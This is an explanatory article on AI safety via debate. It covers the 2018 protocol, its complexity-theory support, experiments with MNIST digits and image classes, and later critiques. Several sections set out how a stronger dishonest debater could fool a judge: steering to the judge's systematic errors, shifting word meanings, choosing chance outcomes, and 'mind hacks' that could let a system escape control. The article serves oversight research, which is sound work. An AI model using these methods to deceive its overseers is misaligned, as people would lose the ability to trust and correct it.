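# Can a judge tell a simple false claim from a simple true one? The final step of AI debate

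## How a debate between two AI systems is meant to end in a claim a person can check

AI safety via debate, or debate, is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and training rewards the system that the judge declares the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that the two systems would narrow their disagreement step by step to a single claim, the final claim, which the judge could check directly.

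### Why human ratings run out

Companies train AI models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training rewards the model for sounding truthful, whether or not it is.

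Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a person can contribute to the training. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block, and the robot can learn by imitation. A person can't demonstrate a backflip for a robot with an unusual body but can see whether the robot has done one, so the robot can learn from human ratings. In a third group of tasks, a person can neither do the work nor judge it, because the behaviour is too complicated or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice.

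A second AI system can help by pointing to the flaw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that such a contract does what the client wanted. A system trained to find flaws need only single out a few lines, which a lawyer can read quickly.

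The criticism may itself be wrong or invented, and the judge may be unable to tell. Then somebody has to criticise the criticism, and so on. Debate is the natural limit of this series, in which two systems attack each other's arguments for as long as either has something useful to add. The general problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors is called scalable oversight, and Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) call it increasingly urgent in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Their example is an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and report only the most surprising one, and even an expert would find the full output very hard to judge directly.

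### The rules of the game

The simplest version of the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: each debater maximises its own chance of winning, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

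The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, and Irving and colleagues suggest giving the win to "the agent who said the most useful true thing". The debate can be about an everyday question, such as whether to interview a job applicant, given a résumé and links to past work.

The game is zero-sum so that each debater has a reason to expose the other's lies. Rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest would require a definition of honesty that training could use, and nobody can give one in advance. If the debaters shared a reward, they could agree on lies that are consistent with each other and both be rewarded.

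The rules let each debater pick its own answer, and both may pick the correct one. Experimenters often assign one side the wrong answer instead, so that they can compare an honest debater with a dishonest one. This is a reasonable test, because if the honest debater can beat any liar, a debater free to choose its answer does best by choosing the truth. But it does not show how often a trained debater would choose to lie.

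The argument between the two systems is mostly a way to train them. After training, a system can stop after step 2 and give its answer. A person also doesn't have to judge every training debate, because a model that has learned to predict human verdicts can judge most of them.

### Equilibrium and self-play

Two debaters are at equilibrium when neither would gain by changing only its own strategy. The hope in the 2018 paper is that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters at equilibrium should tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for details that the other has missed. This implies little about debaters who are not at equilibrium. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adds that honesty must also be the best strategy for debaters with realistic limits on their computing power, because otherwise training may never reach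 the equilibrium.

The proposed training method is self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself, as in the training of the strongest Go and chess programs. At first both copies are weak, so Alice (the customary name for the first debater) only has to beat a beginner, Bob. As Alice improves, Bob has to improve too, so the game gets harder without anyone having to design a series of exercises.

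*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at Google DeepMind in which one model played both parts in debates on mathematics problems. As Alice it wrote a solution, and as Bob it wrote a critique of it. A weaker model, which the training left unchanged, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one instead of zero, which doesn't change the equilibria. Training on both parts updated the same set of weights.

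No theorem guarantees that self-play will settle at an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe how it could cycle instead. Both debaters become honest and, with no lies left to expose, gradually lose the ability to expose them. One debater then starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against opponents saved from earlier stages sometimes prevents such cycles.

### One line of argument for a whole tree

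Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska". A person who hears only this answer cannot tell whether a better destination exists. Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

A judge who can correctly rank any two destinations needs only the two opening answers. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can win by naming a better one, so Alice can win only by naming the best. The judge does not have to search through all the destinations, because Bob has an incentive to do so. The later statements matter because real judges cannot always rank destinations correctly. In this example, the judge has overlooked a drawback of Bali and does not know about the remedy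 for it.

This exchange leaves out many relevant points, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and that Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States. The full case for or against a destination is a tree in which every answer branches into possible objections, every objection into possible replies, and so on. If a debater could choose among ten sensible statements at each turn, six turns would allow a million different debates, and the judge reads only one of them.

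That one debate can stand for the rest because of how the debaters choose. Bob has searched for the objection that does the most damage to Alaska. If Alaska survives it, the judge can infer that Alaska would also have survived the weaker objections which Bob passed over. The same reasoning applies to Alice's choice of reply, and to every later turn. (A single game of Go between strong players is evidence about the opening moves in a similar way.)

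This works only under rules that would feel harsh in ordinary conversation. The first is that a debater who switches arguments concedes. Suppose Alice had responded to Bob's suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii". Hawaii may be the better holiday, but Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and Alice has abandoned Alaska. The second rule is that a debater can win by exposing one bad argument, without answering the others. Irving and colleagues suspect that human judges will find this second rule unintuitive. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak point, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

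Later versions of debate keep the single path and make the narrowing explicit. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims, Bob picks one to dispute, and they repeat this to a fixed depth, where a person judges only the last sub-claim. Bob may also object that the breakdown is too fragile to rely on. In theory, debate can greatly reduce human effort. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the amount of transcript the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Doubling the size then adds roughly a fixed amount of reading. However, the judge in that proof is an algorithm, and people may read their portion less well.

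### What depends on the opponent

A single debate is evidence only if the opponent argued well. If Bob had never heard of expedited passports, Alaska would have won, and the transcript would have looked just as orderly. Michael and colleagues saw this happen when they had people, many of them competitive debaters from New York University, argue over questions about short stories that the judge had not read. In 46% of the cases where the judge chose wrongly, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Stronger debaters should miss less, but the figure also means that a reader who sees only the transcript cannot easily tell a sound win from one where the opponent missed a reply.

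The debaters need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. Self-play mostly ensures this, since both debaters run on the same weights, but the order of speaking can still favour one side. Irving and colleagues suggest having both debaters speak at once, or holding each debate twice with the order reversed.

To measure what an opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, one expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the expert but hears no opponent. In the holiday example, Alice would argue for Alaska alone, and the judge would have to think of Bali without help. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF, because the expert deliberately argues for a falsehood in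 half of the sessions, whereas a model trained on ratings might be right more often. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

### When a debate may stop

The holiday example also shows why the judge's feeling of certainty is a poor signal to stop. After Bob says "Bali", the judge may think Bali is obviously right, having forgotten about the passport. After Alice mentions the passport, the judge may be just as sure of Alaska, not knowing that an expedited service exists. Both times the judge is wrong to think the matter settled. The first verdict agrees with where the exchange stands after Bob's last statement, but only by luck, because a judge who stopped after Bob said "Bali" would have chosen it even if no passport could have arrived in time.

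Irving and colleagues let the debaters decide when to stop. A debate ends when neither side expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and the losing side resigns. The debaters are better placed to decide this because they know what remains unsaid.

Experiments have often used simpler endings. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave each debater three turns. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop and deducted a few points for every extra round. In 33% of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters could not answer the judge's final reasoning. This is the error in the holiday example, so these results may understate what debate could do under its original stopping rule.

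Under this rule, researchers can test the method by asking for the judge's opinion after every statement. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side when the debate reaches its limit, the method is not working. But a settled opinion can still be wrong. Irving and colleagues want the debate to reach a statement that the judge can judge correctly, and by "correctly" they mean that the other debater sees no way to change the judge's mind. Suppose the traveller is convinced that no passport office ever delivers within two weeks, and no evidence will change that belief. Bob, who is right, resigns, and Alaska wins within the rules.

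### Two views of the final claim

Supporters of debate expect such cases to be rare. They argue that a dishonest debater has to defend something false at every stage, and each stage is narrower than the one before, so the liar must end on a simple falsehood that the judge can recognise. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes reaching a claim "simple enough for direct judging". Critics reply that a debater much stronger than the judge can foresee where each line of argument leads, and may therefore end the debate on a falsehood that the judge will accept. This could succeed even if the judge is generally reliable, as long as the debater can steer towards a systematic error, meaning a mistake that the judge makes predictably on some kind of claim.

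Some of the doubts about human judges come from the inventors of debate. The OpenAI summary acknowledged that people might judge badly even after the debaters had reached the simplest disputed facts. Irving, later at the UK AI Security Institute, returned to the problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. People might be wrong about only a small fraction of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could bring them questions drawn mostly from that fraction. Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, therefore say that a developer would need to defend the assumption that human input is good on the questions people actually have to judge. Irving was still arguing about scalable oversight in August 2026, in a public debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In the *Transcript* by gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky begins by saying that current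 human institutions can't align superhuman systems, and Irving signals strong disagreement.

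## 2018: Why a dishonest debater should end up defending a simple falsehood

The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present it as a hypothesis that experiments would have to test for each kind of question. The reasoning behind it has four premises.

1. A false answer rests on at least one false part.
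2. The opponent can find a false part.
3. The debaters can narrow the dispute to that part.
4. The judge can recognise that part as false.

If all four hold, anyone who defends a false answer loses to a capable opponent.

The debaters have to find the false part of the answer so that the judge can recognise it. Narrowing the dispute depends on both the debaters and the judge, because the judge has to see at every stage that the answer fails if the disputed part fails. The premise that a false answer has a false part is a claim about arguments in general.

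### From a false answer to a false part

If an answer must be true whenever all its supporting claims are true, then a false answer must have at least one false supporting claim. Li and colleagues treat this as the classic debate strategy, but they also consider looser arguments that can hold even if a few supporting claims are false. In their example, the judge will accept a statistical assumption if most published papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do.

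With 99 papers, Alice would count 66 in favour. If the assumption lacks a majority, at most 49 papers support it, so she has misdescribed at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about one chance in four of finding a misdescribed paper. But if Alice counts only 50 papers in favour, one misdescribed paper is enough to make her answer false, and Bob may have to check all 50. A liar can therefore make the false part harder to find by choosing an argument that needs fewer false parts. The 2018 theory avoids this difficulty by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Real debaters may face arguments so large that searching for the flaw is hopeless, as *Debate update* describes.

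A true answer may also rest on a part that is slightly wrong, which is a problem for an honest debater. This is likely when many weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong case. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if its defender has overstated it. In the online discussion of their paper, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, doubted that this would be enough. He argued that an honest debater with limited time will be too confident about some points and not confident enough about others, so the opponent can look for the most overconfident claim and attack only that. Christiano replied that some mechanism could probably fix the problem. Until one exists, debate may be biased against true answers that depend on many weak pieces of evidence.

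### Narrowing the dispute

Christiano also explained in that discussion why he thought an opponent helps narrow a debate. He was comparing debate with amplification, a related method in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions, which can be split again, and giving them to an AI system. If an error lies deep in this tree of subquestions, training may never reach it. In a debate, he argued, an honest debater who plays to win has a reason to steer the discussion to the error, which helps the judge.

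Narrowing only works if the debaters commit to specific claims. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof several thousand pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake in the proof is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. Alice can't now reject the theorem, because by naming the *first* mistake she has accepted everything before it. The debate has to stay within that one step until a single inference is left.

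That inference may still contain words that the judge doesn't know. Suppose both debaters agree that a certain "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that left adjoints and forgetful functors are unique. But Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that Alice is wrong. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether people are good at checking statements whose terms they don't understand.

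The debate also has to end with something the judge can inspect. The paper points out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

### What optimal play could achieve with a perfect judge

The main theoretical support for debate comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads the question and the debate and returns 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of a feasible computation. The debaters may use unlimited computing power.

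Without any debaters, H can answer only the questions that it can solve by itself. These make up the class called P. If one system may offer a solution *x* for H to check, H can also handle the class NP, which includes problems such as large sudoku puzzles, where checking a completed grid is easy but finding one may be hard. A second system, which may object, extends the reach further. If Alice makes a statement *x* and Bob replies with *y*, Alice can force a win exactly when

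∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

where *q* is the question, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". In words, there exists a statement by Alice that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add further turns:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*x*₃ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1.

There exists an opening statement by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there exists a further statement by Alice such that, for every further reply, and so on, the judge finally accepts. Alice's turns use "there exists" because she needs only one good statement each time, while Bob's use "for every" because her case has to hold up against any reply he might make.

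If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, such debates can decide every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is who will win from a given position in a version of Go with a limited number of moves. Two perfect debaters can settle this by playing the game out, and the judge only needs to know the rules and count the score.

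The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer. The two-sentence proof uses a textbook result that every problem in PSPACE can be written as the alternating formula with some suitable H, and that H can then be the judge. Li and colleagues trace the underlying idea to 1981 work on "alternating Turing machines" by Chandra and colleagues. The 2018 paper applied it to supervising AI systems.

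The theorem assumes a judge who never errs, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion, which describes the model's judges as "limited but free of error". If H sometimes gives the wrong verdict, the formula still has a value and perfect debaters still play according to it. But the value now depends on whether Alice can get H to accept, which can differ from whether her answer is true. The theorem also lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, but a designer using human judges has to work with the abilities people have. Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that above some threshold of judging ability, only the strength of the debaters limits what debate can do. They leave open whether people are above that threshold.

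Later theory made the judge's task much smaller but kept this assumption. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice writes out every intermediate result of the computation that the judge would otherwise have to perform, and Bob points to one result that he says is wrong. The judge looks up that result and the two values Alice derived it from. For a question one million bits long, the judge needs to read only about 20 bits. The final claim could be as simple as "1 AND 0 equals 1", but the whole verdict depends on the judge getting it right.

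In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list several ways the 2018 model departs from reality, including that human judgement is noisy and expensive. Their protocols tolerate random noise in the judge's answers. They leave for future work the case where debaters exploit questions that people systematically get wrong.

### Counting primes, and a claim that looks true

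Irving and colleagues show how narrowing works with the example of counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are in a range and how many of them lie in each half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob challenges a half whose count is wrong, Alice splits it again, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge then checks whether that number is prime.

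The figures below are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, but there are 25. Each range includes its lower end and excludes its upper end, and the true counts are in brackets.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count for the lower part | Alice's count for the upper part | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100, 26 primes (25) | 0–50: 15 (15) | 50–100: 11 (10) | 50–100 |
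| 50–100, 11 primes (10) | 50–75: 6 (6) | 75–100: 5 (4) | 75–100 |
| 75–100, 5 primes (4) | 75–88: 2 (2) | 88–100: 3 (2) | 88–100 |
| 88–100, 3 primes (2) | 88–94: 2 (1) | 94–100: 1 (1) | 88–94 |
| 88–94, 2 primes (1) | 88–91: 1 (1) | 91–94: 1 (0) | 91–94 |
| 91–94, 1 prime (0) | 91: 1 (0) | 92–94: 0 (0) | 91 |

At each stage the judge checks only that Alice's two counts add up to the count she is defending, for instance that 15 and 11 make 26. Because her total is one too high, at least one of the two counts must also be too high, and she ends up defending the final claim "91 is prime".

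The protocol is efficient because doubling the range adds only one more challenge. About 30 challenges are enough for all numbers below one billion. The judge never counts the primes, although Alice and Bob must know the correct counts.

A person may well think that 91 is prime, although an algorithm that tests it will find that it is not. The number 91 is odd, it doesn't end in 5, its digits don't add up to a multiple of 3, and it isn't in the multiplication tables that most people learn at school. Alice was able to choose it because each time she split a range, she decided which half would contain the extra prime, and an honest Bob had to continue the debate in that half. She could have ended on any of the 75 numbers from 0 to 99 that are not prime, but with most of them she would have lost at once. Of the composite numbers below 100, only 49, 77 and 91 have no factor of 2, 3 or 5, and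 many people will recognise 49 as 7 times 7 and 77 as 7 times 11.

If the debate stopped once it reached a single number, Alice might therefore win with a false count. Under the stopping rule, the debate continues because Bob expects another statement to change the judge's mind. He adds, "91 is 7 times 13." The judge does the multiplication, and Alice has no reply.

This makes the premise about the judge easier to satisfy. The judge can reject "91 is prime" without spotting the error unaided, as long as a short refutation exists, the honest debater knows it, and the judge can check it. But the judge also has to recognise simple truths. Suppose Alice honestly says 25 and Bob is the liar. All her counts are correct, so Bob can challenge either half and lead the debate to, say, "97 is prime", which he denies. No single multiplication proves Alice right. She has to point out that none of 2, 3,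 5 and 7 divides 97, and that any composite number below 100 has at least one of them as a factor. This argument is longer for the judge to follow than 7 × 13 = 91.

Arithmetic is a favourable case because every final claim has a proof that a patient person can check. Irving and colleagues note that people routinely reason with complex concepts that nobody knows how to formalise. A debate about such concepts could end on a false claim that looks true, with no simple check like multiplying 7 by 13 to expose it.

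### Handwritten digits and a judge that sees six pixels

The 2018 paper reports one formal experiment. Language models were then too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the few pixels they revealed. The judge's limited view represented a person's limited understanding.

Irving and colleagues used two small neural networks as judges. They trained one to recognise digits from six pixels picked at random from the bright part of the image, and the other to do so from four. They did not train the judges further. In each debate, one player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The players took turns revealing bright pixels and could not lie about them. The player whose digit received the higher score from the judge won. The players needed no training because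 they chose pixels by a computer search, which simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and could query the judge throughout.

In the main version, the liar had to commit to one wrong digit before the first pixel was revealed. The researchers ran the debate with each of the nine wrong digits for every image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. In the other version, the liar didn't have to choose a digit and won if the judge's best guess was any wrong digit.

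| | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Honest player wins, liar not committed | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Honest player wins, liar committed | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The debate results are averages over games where the honest player moved first and games where the liar did. Moving second was an advantage. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 68.4% when moving second and 51.0% when moving first.

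Irving and colleagues suggest that debate does better than random pixels because an image usually contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. This would be a small example of lying being harder than refuting a lie. Requiring the liar to commit to one wrong digit raised the honest player's share of wins by 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and by 25.5 percentage points with four. Without this commitment, the liar can reveal a pixel that fits several wrong digits and see which one the judge comes to favour. A committed liar has to keep defending the same digit, like the traveller's adviser who could not switch from Alaska to Hawaii.

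With random pixels, the judge's mistakes showed no obvious pattern. In the debates with six pixels, successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. The search had found the judge's most predictable mistakes. The researchers suspect that the rules were partly responsible, because they allowed players to reveal only bright pixels. Otherwise, an honest player could have shown that a digit was not an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright.

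The experiment is limited evidence for the four premises. The players never narrowed a dispute to one claim, and neither could make a false statement about the evidence. The judge weighed all the revealed pixels together. The comparison with random pixels also doesn't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a later version of the experiment that addresses this last gap. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge 4 of them. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single agent picks the class and all four cells the judge sees. They used digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs, each in an original and an altered form. Against a judge trained only on random cells, the agent in a debate at full strength named the correct class more often than the consultant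 did on all six sets of images, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points.

But the researchers also tried a method with no opponent and no choice of evidence. They averaged the same judge's scores over every possible selection of four cells and took the class with the highest average. Debate never beat this method by more than 2.9 points. The researchers conclude that the opponent mostly kept the agent away from rare selections that happen to fool the judge. When they trained the judge on the debates themselves, which made it harder to fool, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. On the original digits, a trained judge that could see the agent's claim reached 94.4% accuracy with consultancy and at most 94.1% with debate.

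These results make the 2018 figures weaker support for the complexity argument, since an opponent seems to have helped mainly by protecting a flawed judge. However, images may be an unusual case, because a few random patches often reveal which digit an image shows. Averaging would help much less with a question about a book, which a few random lines will rarely answer.

### Cat or dog

A second game from 2018 is closer to the argument, because people played it in ordinary language and it does narrow to a final claim. Two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the human judge can't see. The debaters may say anything and draw rectangles to show the judge where something is in the picture. Each may also reveal one pixel during the debate, and the pixel is always genuine.

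In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice says truthfully that the picture shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, can't admit this, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. Bob needs another lie to explain why it isn't, and each lie has to fit everything he has said before. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice wins by revealing it.

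Even with a limit of one pixel, the threat of a check can settle many claims that nobody checks. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can win by revealing it. If he reveals nothing, the judge can take Alice's word for the colour.

Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game once the players knew how to play. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance, because inventing a detailed and consistent lie takes a lot of mental effort. A capable AI system might not have that difficulty. They played only informally at OpenAI, published no win rates, and left a proper experiment for later.

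The game also ends with a claim about the colour of a pixel, and the website displays the true colour, so a judge who has followed the debate can hardly get it wrong. Irving and colleagues concede that a person could accept the results for cats and dogs and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions, where the judge may be unwilling to give up a mistaken conviction.

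## 2018 to 2019: How a stronger player could hide a deviation in steps that each look right

Irving and colleagues, who proposed AI debate, often compared it with the board game Go. A novice who sees one move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, can't tell whether it is the best move. But a second copy can show a countermove, the first can answer it, and so on until the game is over and the novice can count the score. They describe AlphaZero as a debate system in which the rules of Go replace the human judge.

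The novice understands almost none of the moves that lead to the final score. Even after a game has ended, an amateur will struggle to say which moves were mistakes. This does no harm in Go, because a bad move loses points whether or not anybody notices it, and the rules always give the correct score. But a person who judges claims can make mistakes. Suppose the novice always counted a certain shape on the board as worth double. Two masters who wanted to win would soon start playing for that shape, using only legal moves.

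In 2018 and 2019, supporters and critics of debate described several ways a strong debater might lead a judge from a true starting point to a false conclusion, with the judge accepting each step along the way.

### Words the judge doesn't understand

A judge who has never heard of a functor can still conclude from the form of the argument that the free functor is unique, provided every word keeps its meaning. In category theory, the branch of mathematics the example comes from, left adjoints are "unique" only in the sense that any two have the same structure. They need not be identical. Alice could then argue that two textbooks must construct a left adjoint in exactly the same way, because left adjoints are unique. A judge who has already accepted the word "unique" several times has no obvious reason to object. Irving and colleagues ask whether a debater could make such a statement, which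 looks logical but has a hidden flaw, without the opponent pointing it out.

If Bob does notice the flaw, he can quote the definition of "unique". The judge then has to compare one sentence with one definition, which is much easier than learning category theory. Bob can't do this if the disputed word is "fair" or "reasonable", because neither has an agreed definition. An argument may also depend on a method of reasoning that is new to people, as probability theory once was. The debater would first have to convince the judge that the method is sound, which Irving and colleagues say might be impossible.

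### A judge who follows three statements at a time

A debate may be too long for the judge to follow even if every step is clear. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at once. In theory, the PSPACE result still holds with such a judge, because a statement can carry forward everything that matters later, as the position on a Go board does. An amateur can check a move by looking only at the board before and after it.

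Later statements in an ordinary argument rarely repeat everything from the earlier ones. Suppose Alice begins with "most patients in the trial improved". Some statements later this has become "patients on the drug improve", and later still "the drug makes patients improve". Each version seems to fit the ones next to it, so the judge has to compare the first with the last to see how much the meaning has changed. Bob can help by quoting the two side by side, but he has to do this at the right place, and the judge has to recognise that the difference is important. Irving and colleagues suspect that people would judge less reliably this way because it feels unnatural.

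### Plausible steps with an improbable total

Debaters can settle a dispute about a long simulation the same way they settle a count of primes, by halving it repeatedly until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. This works if every step follows with certainty from the one before. If the simulation includes chance events, Alice may be able to choose their outcomes. Irving and colleagues point out that every step could then be plausible while the final result is extremely improbable.

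Suppose the question is how a gambler will typically fare after betting one pound on heads in each of 100 fair coin flips. Alice presents a run with 65 heads, which leaves the gambler 30 pounds ahead. Bob can't object to any single flip, because heads is always possible. He also can't object that this exact sequence is improbable, because every sequence has the same probability. He has to choose a quantity that usually falls within a narrow range, such as the number of heads, and show that Alice's run falls outside it. A fair coin gives 65 or more heads in only about one run in 570.

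Irving and colleagues suggest this kind of reply, but they doubt that a suitable quantity exists for every simulation. Bob could instead show that a single run can't settle the question by presenting a second run, just as plausible as Alice's, that leads to a different answer. But a liar could use the same reply against an honest, typical run. A third possibility is to fix all the chance events in advance, as part of the question. This satisfies the theorem, but real AI systems probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game, especially if small differences grow quickly. Irving and colleagues left the problem open.

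Chance can also help the judge if neither debater controls it. In the podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), Irving gave the example of the average height of people in the world. Without chance, the debaters would have to split the population repeatedly until they disagreed about one person. With chance, one debater, Alice, names an average, someone picks a person at random, and Alice loses points according to the square of the difference between her figure and that person's height. Her best choice is the true average, so the debate needs only two steps. Irving thought vaguer judgements would be harder to deal with, such as a feeling, based on a great deal of past weather, that it will rain tomorrow.

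### When one debater knows something the other doesn't

Self-play gives both debaters the same weights, but they may not be equally strong in a particular debate. In the online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, Christiano said that a model will probably be better at arguing some sides of a question than others. Another commenter pointed out that debaters can have private knowledge even if they start with the same information. For example, Alice might run a long computation before the debate. If Bob hasn't run it and can't repeat it in time, Alice can lie about the result.

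Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output) from earlier turns. They expect this would make an intentional lie trivial to discover, although the debater who discovers it might still be unable to refute it. Reading activations would help less against a false statement that Alice believes.

Two equally matched debaters may also both be too weak. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving imagined a debate about whether black swans exist, in a world that contains exactly one. Alice says there are none, and that Bob could point to one if there were. If Bob can't find it, Alice wins. The judge has reasoned sensibly, since an opponent's failure to find a counterexample is supposed to be evidence. Irving acknowledged that the case for short debates depends heavily on the debaters being very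 strong.

### Appeals aimed at the judge

A debater might also try to influence the judge directly instead of arguing about the question. Irving and colleagues consider an extreme form they call a mind hack, in which an AI system uses text to make a person do something dangerous. They think one short sentence is unlikely to be enough, so if the rules allow only short statements, Bob should have time to warn the judge. They also hope researchers would notice the first successes, for example because a debater suddenly began to win whenever it spoke first. But noticing wouldn't help if the first successful hack let the system escape human control.

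In the discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, Wei Dai objected that this defence assumes Bob knows about the same weakness in the judge, recognises that Alice is trying to use it, and can convince the judge before it takes effect. Wei Dai asked how anyone could know that this is possible for every weakness people have. The warning sign might not appear either, because some weaknesses can be exploited only on certain topics. If a judge is prone to believe conspiracy theories, a debater may be able to use this only in debates about history or current events. Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, replied that he was "not sold on debate as a defense" against such attacks. He thought that short statements would help but not solve the problem.

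A debater who is about to lose can also falsely warn that the opponent is manipulating the judge and that it is dangerous to read any further. The judge needs the opponent's answer to find out that the warning is false, but reading that answer is risky if the warning is true.

### A debate that went wrong at the question

Irving also tried debates between human experts. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he described one in which two people who knew quantum computing debated whether the class BQP contains NP, before a judge who did not know the field. BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in a feasible time with a small chance of error, so the question is whether quantum computers could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

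Irving explained how an honest debater could expose a liar on this question. If the liar gives a false definition of NP, the opponent can point to the definition on Wikipedia. If the liar says that quantum computers can solve every problem in NP, the opponent can ask for an algorithm that does so. Nobody knew of one, so the liar would have to make one up. The honest debater could then keep asking for details to narrow the flaw down to some simple algebra, which the judge could check by hand or with a computer program. Most of these moves were hypothetical examples of how Irving hoped an expert debate would go.

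Irving went on to describe a less encouraging debate, in which he argued for the truth. Early on, the judge subtly misunderstood how he had framed the question. Irving didn't notice and never corrected the mistake, which made the honest side's case seem harder than it was. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) reports that the layperson who was present picked the liar. The interview gives the impression that this was the debate about BQP, but according to the paper, the question was whether the classes P and BPP are probably equal. BPP consists of the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it may use random numbers and make an error with a small probability, so the question is whether these allowances let it solve any problems outside P.

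Whichever debate it was, the mistake was not caused by a difficult final claim. Narrowing the dispute doesn't help a judge who has misunderstood the question, because the judge can check every narrower claim correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about who won.

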